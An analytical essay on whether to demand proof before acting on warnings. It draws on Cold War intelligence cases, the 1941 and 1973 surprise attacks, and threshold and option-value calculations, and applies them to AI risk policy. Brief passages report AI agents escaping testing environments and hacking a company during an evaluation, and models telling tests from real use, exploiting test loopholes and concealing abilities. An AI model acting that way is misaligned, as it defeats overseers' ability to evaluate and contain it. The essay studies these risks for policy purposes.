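# Demanding proof before acting on warnings: historical cases and AI risk

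## What counts as a warning, and why it cannot be proof

A warning is notice of a danger that has not yet arrived. The people who must act on warnings, such as presidents, health ministers, legislators and company boards, usually get a probability rather than a fact. It rests on fragmentary evidence that some competent adviser reads differently, and it comes when acting has obvious drawbacks and waiting has none that anyone can see. Since the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, intelligence services have worked on how to respond to real but inconclusive evidence of grave danger. Health authorities face the same question at the start of every outbreak, and governments now face it over artificial intelligence.

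Waiting for proof before acting on a warning is a problem for some dangers, because the proof comes at the same time as the harm. Waiting is still more reasonable than it may sound, since precautions cost money and use up goodwill, and many warnings turn out to be false alarms.

### The basic terms

An *ambiguous warning* is evidence that fits both a coming danger and a harmless explanation. For example, troops gathering on a border may be preparing to invade or holding an annual exercise. An *unambiguous warning* is evidence so clear that no reasonable person would doubt the danger, and it usually becomes available only just before the danger strikes. Military planners use both terms, but the line between them is hard to draw. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, recalls a planning session at which US officers argued for more than 90 minutes over what would count as unambiguous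 and disagreed more at the end than at the start. At Pearl Harbor, even radar detection of the attacking force had a plausible harmless explanation. Radar on Oahu picked up the Japanese aircraft about an hour before the attack, but the officer on duty took them for American bombers due in from the mainland and told the radar operators to disregard them.

*Strategic warning* is early notice to top decision-makers that a serious threat is probable, though its timing is often unknown. *Tactical warning* concerns when, where and how a particular attack will happen. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, compares the government to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still decide to buy better locks. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found intelligence writers using the terms in contradictory ways and would stop using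 them. The distinction is still useful for deciding what to do, because a homeowner who learned that a burglar was coming tonight would call the police rather than shop for locks.

A decision-maker can err by acting on a warning of a danger that does not come (a *false alarm*) or by failing to act on a warning of one that does (a *missed warning*).

How often each happens depends partly on the *standard of evidence*, which is how strong the evidence must be before someone takes a given action. The *burden of proof* falls on the side that loses if the evidence stays inconclusive, either those who say a thing is dangerous or those who say it is safe. People often confuse the two. A medicines regulator demands strong evidence and places the burden on the manufacturer, so a drug with inconclusive trials stays off the market. A legislator who demands equally strong evidence that an AI model is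 dangerous places the burden on those who warn about it, so an inconclusive result leaves the model on sale. The *precautionary principle* is the much-disputed rule that lack of full certainty is no reason to delay measures against a serious harm.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding a high standard of evidence is not a neutral preference for good science, because too high a standard can lead regulators to systematically neglect certain risks. It also cites the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for evidence-based policy helped to delay regulation and protect industry. These cases show that interested parties can abuse the demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes it is doing so.

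### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI version of this problem the *evidence dilemma*. The abilities of AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk entrenching measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed in the meantime. The report is the second in a series that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and it drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, and naming the dilemma does not settle whether acting too early or waiting too long is worse.

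The evidence is thinner for some AI risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical support for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The support for dangers that depend on abilities AI may yet acquire comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. A worrying laboratory result is almost inherently an ambiguous warning, since a sceptic can always reply that it may not hold outside the laboratory. Reassuring results have also become weaker evidence, because AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

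The evidence also changes while people argue about it. The report covers work published before December 2025 and judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, meaning AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, linked a more intense debate about AI risk to recent incidents in which autonomous AI agents had escaped their testing environments. Such escapes are consistent with a poorly secured test environment, but also with the early stage of a serious danger. Anyone who demands evidence that fits only the second explanation may have to wait for a much worse incident.

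### Warning as a judgment of probability

Cold War intelligence analysts had to give advice on evidence of this kind for decades. One of them, Cynthia Grabo, worked for the US government from 1942 to 1980, mostly as a specialist in warning of attack. Her book *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) condenses a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s.

Her method starts by distinguishing indicators from indications. An *indicator* is a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities, and analysts keep lists of such steps to watch for. An *indication* is information that the adversary is actually taking one. For example, calling up reserves is an indicator, and a report that four divisions of reservists mobilised last week is an indication. Analysts look mainly for the steps on their lists, so an adversary who prepares in a way that nobody listed can go largely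 unnoticed, as Egypt did before it attacked Israel in 1973.

No number of indications amounts to proof. Grabo describes a warning as a hypothesis that can be "neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late", because an attack depends on decisions that people may not yet have made or may still reverse. In the last week of August 1939, nearly everyone recognised that war in Europe was imminent, but nobody could have proved it. Any intelligence service could have offered at most a very high probability, and the evidence in most crises since then has been much weaker.

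Officials usually accept this in principle, but they tend to forget it under the pressure of an actual threat. They press analysts for a plain yes or no, or demand a degree of proof that nobody can obtain. Grabo observed that the more dangerous the action an official may have to take, the more proof he is likely to want. A drastic measure should need better grounds than a mild one, but this rule leaves out the size of the harm that the measure might prevent. Grabo insisted that a warning's importance does not depend on the odds alone. An even chance that a country will attack within a year is an emergency, while the same chance that it will finish a road to its border is a minor item. Weighing the possible harm against the drawbacks of acting gives an *action threshold*, the lowest probability of harm at which a given measure is justified.

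The wording of a warning can also obscure how probable the threat is. Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, found that colleagues who had drafted estimates together understood words such as "possible" and "unlikely" quite differently. Committees make this worse by agreeing on vague wording that hides their disagreement from the official who reads it. Grabo describes texts that used phrases such as "is possibly considering" an attack because those who thought the attack likely and those who thought it unlikely could both sign them.

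Grabo's broader complaint about consensus was that, in past crises, the most nearly correct judgments had often come from a minority. This was usually a minority within every agency, so no agency as a whole dissented and the usual dissenting footnote never appeared. Lone voices are often wrong too, and Grabo conceded that agreed judgments are probably right more often than not. She wanted a proper hearing for analysts who knew the evidence and had been through earlier crises. Still, if she is right, waiting until the experts agree is a poor way for an official to test whether the danger is real.

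Waiting does not reliably improve the evidence. According to Grabo, the last days or weeks before a surprise attack may bring fewer signs than the period before, perhaps because most of the preparations are complete. An official who mistakes this lull for a reduced threat relaxes just before the attack. Even when the evidence does get clearer, there may be fewer ways to prevent the threat. Proctor describes a model from the US Defense Warning Network in which the room for preventive decisions shrinks as a threat becomes more likely and less ambiguous.

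China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 shows how much evidence can accumulate without anyone acting on it. On 3 October Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador that their forces would enter Korea if US and UN troops crossed the 38th parallel. From about 26 October US and UN troops were in contact with Chinese units and took prisoners. In mid-November an interagency committee in Washington issued what Grabo considers a substantial, if muted, warning of major intervention. Nobody halted the advance towards the Chinese border or prepared defences, and the Chinese offensive began on 26 November. Analysts later applied Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability as new information comes in, and got odds of 3 to 1 (75%) in favour of major intervention as of mid-November. Grabo thought that the best-informed warning analysts might have said 5 to 1 at the time, or about 83%. Both figures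 are reconstructions, and Grabo cautioned that evidence tends to look clearer in retrospect than it did in the crisis. But even a considerably lower probability would have been a strong reason to prepare defensive positions.

Still, not every alarm is worth heeding. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, many of the officials who had been most surprised became the most worried that Romania would be next. One senior intelligence official argued that because they had failed to take the worst-case view of Czechoslovakia, they must now take it of Romania. There was almost no sign of a Soviet troop build-up on the Romanian border, and no invasion followed. The officials had lowered their standard of evidence because of their last mistake, and nothing about Romania justified this. Grabo reports that most professional warning analysts would still rather raise several false alarms than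 miss one real attack. She also reports that officials who have heard too many false alarms make it clear they want no more, and analysts become more reluctant to warn.

### Planning and deciding without certainty

A government that can't expect proof of a threat can plan to act without it. Copple, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, proposes roughly this for military planning. According to Copple, many in the US defence establishment assume that unambiguous warning will always arrive in time for the final preparations. But for that to happen, an intelligence service must collect the right information, analysts must interpret it correctly, and a decision-maker must then choose to act and choose the right action. A failure at any step is enough for the attack to come as a surprise. Copple therefore wants plans that start from ambiguous warning, such as an adversary's military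 posture and its readiness to begin a war.

Grabo had similarly argued that if the US Navy had routinely dispersed its ships from Pearl Harbor, the fleet would have survived even if every assessment of Japanese intentions had been wrong.

Copple's case is hard to assess because nearly all the examples are attacks that took place. Judging the downsides of planning on ambiguous warning would also require a count of the ambiguous warnings that led to nothing, which Copple does not give. The argument looks strong for dispersing ships, which is cheap and threatens nobody, but weaker for calling up reservists, which is expensive and which an adversary may answer by mobilising too.

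Jack Davis, who had worked with the CIA since 1956, described a different failure. He judged from the public record that intelligence agencies had given strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack before 11 September 2001, and that policy officials had received and believed it. The officials did not take protective measures on the necessary scale. Davis notes that some observers called this *inconvenient warning*. The officials accepted the threat at one level but were not as committed to it as they might have been to a conclusion of their own, and they were unwilling to bear the political and economic consequences of acting.

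Davis's remedy was to involve policy officials in every phase of the work. They would help choose the topics, allocate the analysts, set the standards and methods, and select and monitor the indicators. When the agreed signs appeared, the official would recognise his own reasoning in the warning. Davis also wanted analysts to focus more on limiting damage than on predicting correctly, and so to put the most damaging plausible threats ahead of the most likely ones. He could point to at least one success in acting on inconclusive evidence, the American effort to defuse preparations for war between India and Pakistan in the early 1990s. He had less evidence for the joint system itself. He modelled it on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, relying on an account he admitted might be romanticised, and he expected inconvenient warnings to become rarer but not to disappear.

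Officials who help write the warnings they will receive could bias them towards their own policies. Davis said the roles of analyst and policymaker had not stayed separate on Vietnam in the 1960s and Central America in the 1980s. His safeguard, zero tolerance of abuses by top leaders, seems weak, because top leaders may be the ones with a policy to defend. Grabo thought analysts' independence was essential, and had seen how they could select facts that favoured a policy without intending to distort. Davis replied, in effect, that independence does little good if nobody listens. He cited a 1996 US commission, which had concluded that analysis being ignored because analysts had too little contact with officials was a greater obstacle than analysis being biased because they had too much.

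### Cuba, 1962: evidence to decide and evidence to persuade

Grabo doubted that a correct warning from analysts would always be enough, even if the leader believed it. Her example was the Cuban missile crisis. On 22 August 1962 the director of the CIA, John McCone, privately told President Kennedy that he suspected the Soviet Union of preparing to put offensive missiles in Cuba. On 13 September Kennedy asserted that there were no such missiles there and committed his administration to act if it discovered any. On 19 September the intelligence agencies formally estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to send them, but on 15 October they found the missiles.

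Grabo argues that Kennedy could not have acted on the September estimate even if it had been correct, though critics have treated it as a notable failure. He had to confront the Soviet Union and justify his actions to Americans and the rest of the world, and for that he needed hard evidence that the missiles were in Cuba or on their way. In her view, his ability to act depended on whether that evidence could be collected, and what the analysts thought "really did not matter".

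This conclusion is awkward for a doctrine of probabilistic warning, and it shows that two kinds of evidence are involved. *Evidence to decide* is enough to convince the person in charge that a measure is worth taking, while *evidence to persuade* is enough to win over the people whose consent or cooperation the measure needs. In a later study of the Cuban evidence, which also used Bayes' theorem, the odds were more than 3 to 1 against the missiles in mid-September and even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before the discovery. An even chance of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba is ample reason for a president to do something, but it would have been hopeless as a public case for confronting a nuclear power.

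The gap between the evidence a leader needs to decide and the evidence needed to persuade others depends on the action. A president can order more reconnaissance on a suspicion, since hardly anyone outside the government has to agree. Grabo's claim that Kennedy could not have acted therefore seems right about a public confrontation but too strong about lesser actions. She notes elsewhere that early, speculative papers can prompt useful intelligence collection. A leader who has enough evidence to decide can thus order a search for evidence that would persuade others.

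Leaders can also make their own position harder by announcing what evidence would make them act. Kennedy in effect did this when he tied action to the discovery of missiles, at a time when his administration was denying that any evidence of them existed. The political scientist Graham Allison, whom Grabo quotes, thought the officials who approved the September estimate understood very well what a contrary finding would imply. If so, Kennedy's public commitment may have affected what his analysts were willing to tell him.

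Allies can also judge the same threat differently. American and British intelligence had warned their own governments of an attack three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Copple recounts that Germany and France did not believe Vladimir Putin was serious, and the invasion surprised them.

The Cuban missile crisis was in one respect a favourable case for waiting for proof, because missiles are physical objects that the United States could find before anyone fired them. Evidence that would persuade the world therefore existed before the harm. There is no comparable evidence to find when an adversary has not yet made a decision, or when an AI system conceals an ability during testing.

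## How to work out whether to act now, wait or do nothing

An official who accepts that proof won't arrive in time still has to decide how likely a danger must be before a particular measure is worth taking. A short calculation gives this probability, called the action threshold.

### The threshold rule

Let *L* be the loss if the danger comes and nobody has prepared, *e* the share of that loss a measure would prevent, *C* the cost of the measure, and *p* the probability that the danger is real. The cost includes everything people give up, such as goodwill and forgone benefits as well as money. They pay C whether or not the danger comes, but they save eL only if it does, so on average the measure saves p × eL. It is worth taking when that average saving exceeds the cost:

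p > C/(eL)

Whether a risk is high enough to act on depends on the action being considered. Suppose an invented danger would cause a loss of 1,000. A light measure, perhaps extra monitoring, costs 6 and prevents 30% of the loss, so it is worth its cost if the risk is above 6/300, or 2%. A heavy measure, perhaps shutting down an industry for some months, costs 120 and prevents 60% of the loss, so its threshold is 120/600, or 20%. At a 10% risk, only the light measure is worth taking, because it saves 30 on average for a cost of 6, while the heavy one saves 60 for a cost of 120.

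The p in the rule is the chance of harm if nobody takes the measure, but published forecasts may already assume that somebody will. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth. A forecaster who expected a successful deflection would put the risk of impact near zero, but that forecast would be no reason to cancel the deflection. Measures also overlap. If the light measure has already cut the possible loss to 700, the threshold for adding the heavy one rises from 20% to about 29%. The rule counts gains and losses to everyone, so a politician who counts only his own will have a different threshold.

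### When waiting is worth it

Officials can also wait for better evidence. Suppose a test result will arrive before the danger strikes. The test is positive 80% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. An official who waits will take the heavy measure only if the test is positive. By then the measure will still cost 120, but it will prevent 30% of the loss instead of 60%.

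Acting now saves 600 if the danger is real and costs 120 in any case, so it is worth 600p − 120. If we wait, the test detects a real danger with probability 0.8p. Acting then saves 300 and costs 120, a net gain of 180, which contributes 144p. The test gives a false alarm with probability 0.1(1 − p), which wastes 120 and so subtracts 12(1 − p). Waiting is therefore worth 144p − 12(1 − p), or 156p − 12. Doing nothing is worth zero.

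| Probability of danger | Value of acting now | Value of waiting for the test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −90 | −4 | Do nothing |
| 10% | −60 | +4 | Wait |
| 20% | 0 | +19 | Wait |
| 30% | +60 | +35 | Act now |

The best choice is to do nothing below about 8%, wait from there to about 24%, and act now above 24%. The prospect of a test has raised the threshold for immediate action from 20% to 24%, which partly supports the politician's instinct to hold out for more evidence. The test has also made a 10% risk worth following up, although the heavy measure would have been a mistake at 10% without it. Below 8%, even a positive result would leave the danger too unlikely to justify the late measure, which has a threshold of 120/300, or 40%.

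The level of risk at which acting now becomes better than waiting depends mostly on how much the delay weakens the measure. If the heavy measure worked just as well after the test, acting now would be best only above a 53% risk. If the test result arrives after the harm, waiting is the same as doing nothing, and the threshold for acting now falls back to 20%. An official facing a 22% risk, who would have been right to wait for a timely test, should then act at once. At 10%, the heavy measure is still not worth taking. The fact that proof will come too late is a good reason not to wait for it, but it doesn't justify a heavy measure on its own.

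The quality of the test matters nearly as much. If it detected only 60% of real dangers and raised false alarms 20% of the time, waiting would be best only between about 18% and 21%. So it seems fair to ask anyone who proposes waiting what evidence they expect, when it will come and how often it will be wrong.

### What can be undone later

Economists use the term *option value*, or *quasi-option value* in environmental economics, for the gain from learning more before making an irreversible choice. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) introduced the idea independently. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

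The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the value of waiting with a forest that a government can either keep or clear for farming. The government knows what the farmland would be worth, but not yet what the forest is worth. It can keep the forest now and clear it later, but it can't undo clearing. In the chapter's invented figures, if the forest turns out to be valuable, keeping it yields 320 and clearing it at that point yields 140. If not, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. A government that waits can choose the better outcome in each case. A government that decides once and for all, by comparing the average outcomes it expects today, gives up that choice and will clear forests too readily.

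In this example the irreversible step is an action, so waiting keeps the options open. But with many dangers, inaction leads to irreversible harm. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, worked through that case for water pollution. Lake trout may never return after the pollution stops, because another fish can take their place. A government can lift its pollution controls if it learns that the lake was never in danger, but if it does nothing and the lake changes for good, later controls won't restore it. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to act early, while there is reason to wait if the measures themselves can't be undone.

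Often both acting and waiting cause losses that can't be undone. The OECD points out that money committed to slowing climate change may be unrecoverable, but the warming that happens while a government waits can't be reversed either. A treatment plant is a milder case because its owner can switch it off, though they can't get back the cost of building it. Option value alone doesn't settle such cases, so someone still has to compare the two losses. Waiting has no option value if nothing more can be learned. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that information arrives whatever the government does, through the passage of time or separate research. That assumption fails where the only way to learn about an activity is to let it go on, because early controls then also reduce what can be learned.

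The effect isn't universal, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. It may also be small. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests which found that option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. An official short of time would probably do better to get L, e and C roughly right first.

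### Whether anyone knows the probability

This arithmetic is of little use if p is a made-up number. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this is true of human extinction caused by AI. They object to governments using such forecasts, though not to the forecasts as an academic exercise. A government that restricts people's freedom, they argue, owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject.

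Insurers can justify a probability by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no comparable record for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones they have never seen, because the system is purely physical. But no such theory covers technological progress and its governance.

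The rest is personal judgment, and judgments differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament that began in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts gave figures between 0.25% and 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on other questions, was 0.38%. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

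A forecaster's record can't show who is right either, because exaggerating the probability of rare events barely affects a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring rules. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that real estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research. They also worry that when L is billions of lives, the threshold becomes so low that the difference between a 1% guess and a 0.01% guess could decide whether a government stops AI development.

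They seem right that nobody can defend a precise figure, but they also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to be unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. That expectation is also a forecast about an unprecedented future, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they criticise. Officials who decline to estimate p still rely on a judgement about it, since rejecting a measure because the risk is unproven in effect treats the risk as below the threshold.

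In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply on the legal site Lawfare, law professor Tokson (2024) argues for regulating without exact numbers, as governments have done for climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. Tokson recommends a *maximin* strategy for a new technology with a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, which means choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome. In the invented example, the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 with no measure, 706 with the light measure and 520 with the heavy one, including the loss from the measure itself. Maximin therefore means choosing the heavy measure whether the risk is 50% or one in a million. Limiting the strategy to nontrivial risks is meant to prevent this, but deciding which risks are nontrivial again requires a probability.

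Tokson also argues that people can use precedents to estimate the chance of each step in an extinction scenario, then multiply these chances to get an overall figure. The precedents are that AI already exceeds people in narrow fields, existing systems have pursued aims their makers did not intend, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. This method makes the reasoning easier to inspect, which answers part of the complaint about justification, but it doesn't make the result much more precise. For example, if the three steps have estimated chances of 40%, 20% and 10%, each given the one before, the overall risk is 0.8%. If every estimate could be half or double the true value, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 6.4%.

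Tokson also relies on a survey in which, by his account, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore numbers that researchers get just by polling their colleagues. The tournament's experts, who had to argue for their figures, gave a median estimate of 3%. The survey is reasonable evidence that many informed people are worried, but weak evidence that the chance is as high as 10%.

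Narayanan and Kapoor later added, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that the effects of a policy are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction". Limiting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, might make it easier to monitor but also leave society dependent on a few points of failure. In the rule, this means e could be negative. If the heavy measure has a 70% chance of preventing 0.6 of the loss and a 30% chance of adding 0.4 to it, its average effect is 0.3 and its threshold doubles to 40%. This seems a stronger objection to drastic measures than the one about p, because if a measure does more harm than good on average, a larger L only increases the harm.

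Their later essays are mostly about which measures to choose. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they accepted that precaution is sometimes warranted but wanted a stronger justification for it. They preferred *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. That September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) looked for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They were writing after hundreds of OpenAI agents had gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favoured a broad range of defences centred on resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

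### How overconfidence distorts the rule

Officials misjudge probabilities on much more ordinary questions too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 military and civilian national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 58% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. On the whole, the officials gave true statements higher ratings than false ones, but 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

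These were quick survey answers, and careful analysis may do better. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. But all nineteen groups of officials he surveyed were overconfident, and more so in forecasts than in statements about the present. The problem looks partly correctable, since officials whom he randomly chose to spend two minutes reading about earlier groups' errors gave noticeably more accurate answers.

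Overconfidence can lead someone using the rule to do too little or too much. Suppose an official puts the invented danger at 10% and so waits for the test. If the true chance is 32%, as it was for Friedman's statements, he should have acted at once. Now suppose he is 90% sure of a danger and takes a very costly measure that is justified only above 70%. If the true chance is 58%, he should not have taken it. The error doesn't change the decision when his estimate and the true chance are on the same side of the threshold.

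Friedman advises officials to treat "likely" as closer to 60% than 90%, and "unlikely" as closer to 40% than 10%. That is sensible for the questions he asked, where true statements were common. Applying it to rare catastrophes would be a mistake, because officials would then treat every far-fetched threat as a 40% risk.

Friedman also found that officials tended to believe whatever possibility a question put forward. For example, he asked some officials how likely it was that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and asked others the reverse. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but they came to 110%. Someone who asks only about the danger may therefore get too high an estimate. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for nuclear centrifuges, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Asking how likely each explanation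 was, including rockets, might have produced a better estimate.

### Using a range instead of a single number

When competent people disagree about p, an official can compare the whole range of their estimates with the thresholds. Suppose the estimates for the invented danger run from 3% to 15%. Throughout that range, the light measure is worth taking and the heavy one is not worth taking now, so the official can decide on both without settling which estimate is right. Whether to wait for the test does depend on the estimate, because waiting loses 7 at 3% and gains 11 at 15%. Both amounts are small compared with the 102 that taking the heavy measure now would lose if the true risk were 3%.

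A range from 10% to 40% makes the decision harder. The official loses about 70 by waiting rather than acting now if the true risk is 40%, and about 64 by acting now rather than waiting if it is 10%. If he takes the midpoint, 25%, as his best guess, he should act now, but by a very small margin. If he thinks the midpoint is as arbitrary as any other figure in the range, changing the measure may be more useful. Halving the cost of the heavy measure would lower the threshold for acting now to about 13%, near the bottom of the range.

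Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, but they add that the policies should help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Taken literally, this requirement is much stricter than the threshold rule. The light measure would fail it, because at zero risk the measure costs 6 and prevents nothing. The same requirement would rule out buying fire insurance. A policy meant to suit the whole range must also be adequate if the highest estimate is right.

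Ranges should change as evidence comes in. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an article in the CIA's journal, recommends that analysts set out several possible outcomes with their relative likelihoods and list signposts, much like Grabo's indicators, that would show which one is approaching. For an official deciding whether to wait, those signposts serve the same purpose as the test in the invented example. Their usefulness therefore depends on how reliable they are and whether they would appear while the measure could still work.

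## Surprise attacks on the Soviet Union in 1941 and Israel in 1973

On 22 June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union with about three million men. On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on two fronts on Yom Kippur, the holiest day in the Jewish calendar. Both attacks surprised governments that had received plenty of warning. The common explanation that the leaders waited for certainty fits Israel's leaders better than Stalin.

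### What reached Stalin

Soviet spies inside the German government reported the invasion plans in detail, and agents in Eastern Europe saw German troops moving east. Britain and the United States also sent warnings. This list comes from Publishers Weekly's *What Stalin Knew*, a short review of a 2005 book by David Murphy, a retired CIA officer who used published collections of Soviet documents. A longer review, *What Stalin Knew* by CIA historian Steury (2006), cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941.

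If Stalin used this intelligence at all, it was to avoid provoking Hitler. He let German aircraft fly reconnaissance deep into Soviet territory and let German soldiers cross the border in search of information. He kept large forces near the border, but German units broke through and encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers. The historian David Reynolds estimates that the Soviet Union lost a quarter of its air force because Stalin had dismissed the warnings.

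Historians still argue about why so many Soviet troops were so far forward. A former Soviet officer who writes as Viktor Suvorov claims Stalin was about to attack Germany. According to Steury, few historians would say that the Soviet military, short of equipment and weakened by Stalin's purges, was ready for such an offensive. Gabriel Gorodetsky, whom Steury finds more persuasive, thinks Stalin meant the deployment as a show of force while he used the peace to rebuild his army.

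Soviet intelligence chiefs had good reason to be careful about what they reported. Ivan Proskurov, the head of military intelligence in 1939–40, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and he prospered. Pavel Fitin of the foreign intelligence service, whose agents reported German plans right up to the attack, kept his post through the war but fell into disgrace afterwards. Other officers could easily have concluded that Proskurov died because of his reports, though Steury does not say that he did. A leader who makes it dangerous to report bad news will tend to receive reports that are more reassuring than the facts justify.

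### Why the evidence looked ambiguous

Germany worked hard to make its troop buildup in the east look harmless, and Hitler personally directed part of the deception. Murphy's book reprints two secret letters in which Hitler told Stalin that the troops were there to escape British bombing and to hide preparations for invading Britain. In the letters, he also gave his word of honour as a head of state that he would not attack. Some historians may doubt that the letters are genuine, but Steury thinks they are hard to dismiss.

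Other harmless explanations for the German build-up did not depend on trusting Hitler. In *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024), published by the Israeli research institute INSS, Azar Gat, a professor of national security at Tel Aviv University, writes that Stalin took the build-up partly as pressure in a dispute over Eastern Europe, especially Romania and its oil, and partly as a defensive move by a Germany that feared a Soviet attack.

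Many of the warnings were also weaker than they look now. Steury mainly criticizes Murphy for too readily treating every report as a warning of the invasion. German troop movements in July 1940 were not necessarily related to it, and neither was Hitler's trip to the Baltic coast in May 1941, during which he visited two battleships. The German ambassador in Moscow also gave a warning, which Steury calls bizarre. In *Stalin and Intelligence*, Holloway also acknowledges that the reports were inconsistent.

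Churchill and Roosevelt both tried to warn Stalin that Germany would attack, but he had no particular reason to trust either of them. Britain was at war with Germany and had an interest in bringing the Soviet Union in. Churchill's warning was therefore weak evidence, because he might well have sent it whether or not it was true. Stalin could reasonably discount it, but that gave him no reason to discount his own spies in Berlin or the German army on his border.

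The figure of 87 is not strong evidence either, since several reports may have described the same troop movement or repeated the same rumour. But Stalin needed only a handful of independent reports to justify precautions, given what an unprepared army stood to lose.

### Whether Stalin was waiting for certainty

Someone waiting for proof should feel less safe as evidence of danger accumulates, but Stalin apparently didn't. He was convinced that Hitler would attempt nothing before settling his war with Britain. Steury argues that once Stalin also believed others were conspiring to deceive him, the slightest ambiguity or hint of an ulterior motive made him surer of the conspiracy. Each new warning could then count as further proof of the plot, and it is hard to see what report would have changed his mind.

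When Stalin was woken with news of the German invasion, he still insisted that it could not be Hitler's doing and must be sabre-rattling by German generals, according to Mallinson's (2021) review of two books on the campaign in *The Spectator*. Hours passed before he issued a general order to fight back by every means.

This looks much more like a fixed belief than a high standard of evidence, though Steury thinks historians may never be able to settle the dispute over what Stalin believed. The reports conflicted, and Stalin had reasons to play for time. Still, Steury agrees with Murphy's main conclusion that the intelligence services served Stalin well and that he alone was responsible for ignoring them. If that is right, an even better report from Berlin would probably have made little difference.

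Distrust of intelligence services is sometimes justified. According to the published summary of Holloway's chapter, Stalin was also wary of their findings about the American atomic bomb, and was undoubtedly right to be. So perhaps his error in 1941 was less that he overruled his services than that he prepared so little for being wrong. His forecast depended on Hitler calculating sensibly, but Hitler was badly informed about Soviet strength. In 1942 Hitler told the Finnish leader Mannerheim that he had had no idea how many tanks the Soviet Union had, but that he would have invaded even if he had known.

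### Israel's need for 48 hours

Israel's defence plan openly depended on warning. David Ben-Gurion, the country's first prime minister, had wanted a small regular army and a large reserve, so that Israel could spend more on development. The army would call up the reservists only when intelligence warned of war (Barnea, 2025, *Strategic Surprise*). By 1973 reservists made up about 80% of the ground forces. Mobilising them took at least 48 hours (Bar-Joseph, 2009, *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*), so military doctrine required at least that much notice.

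Major General Eli Zeira, Israel's director of military intelligence, had assured the army that it would get enough warning. A state inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found no grounds for such an absolute promise. It also found that the army had relied on the promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack.

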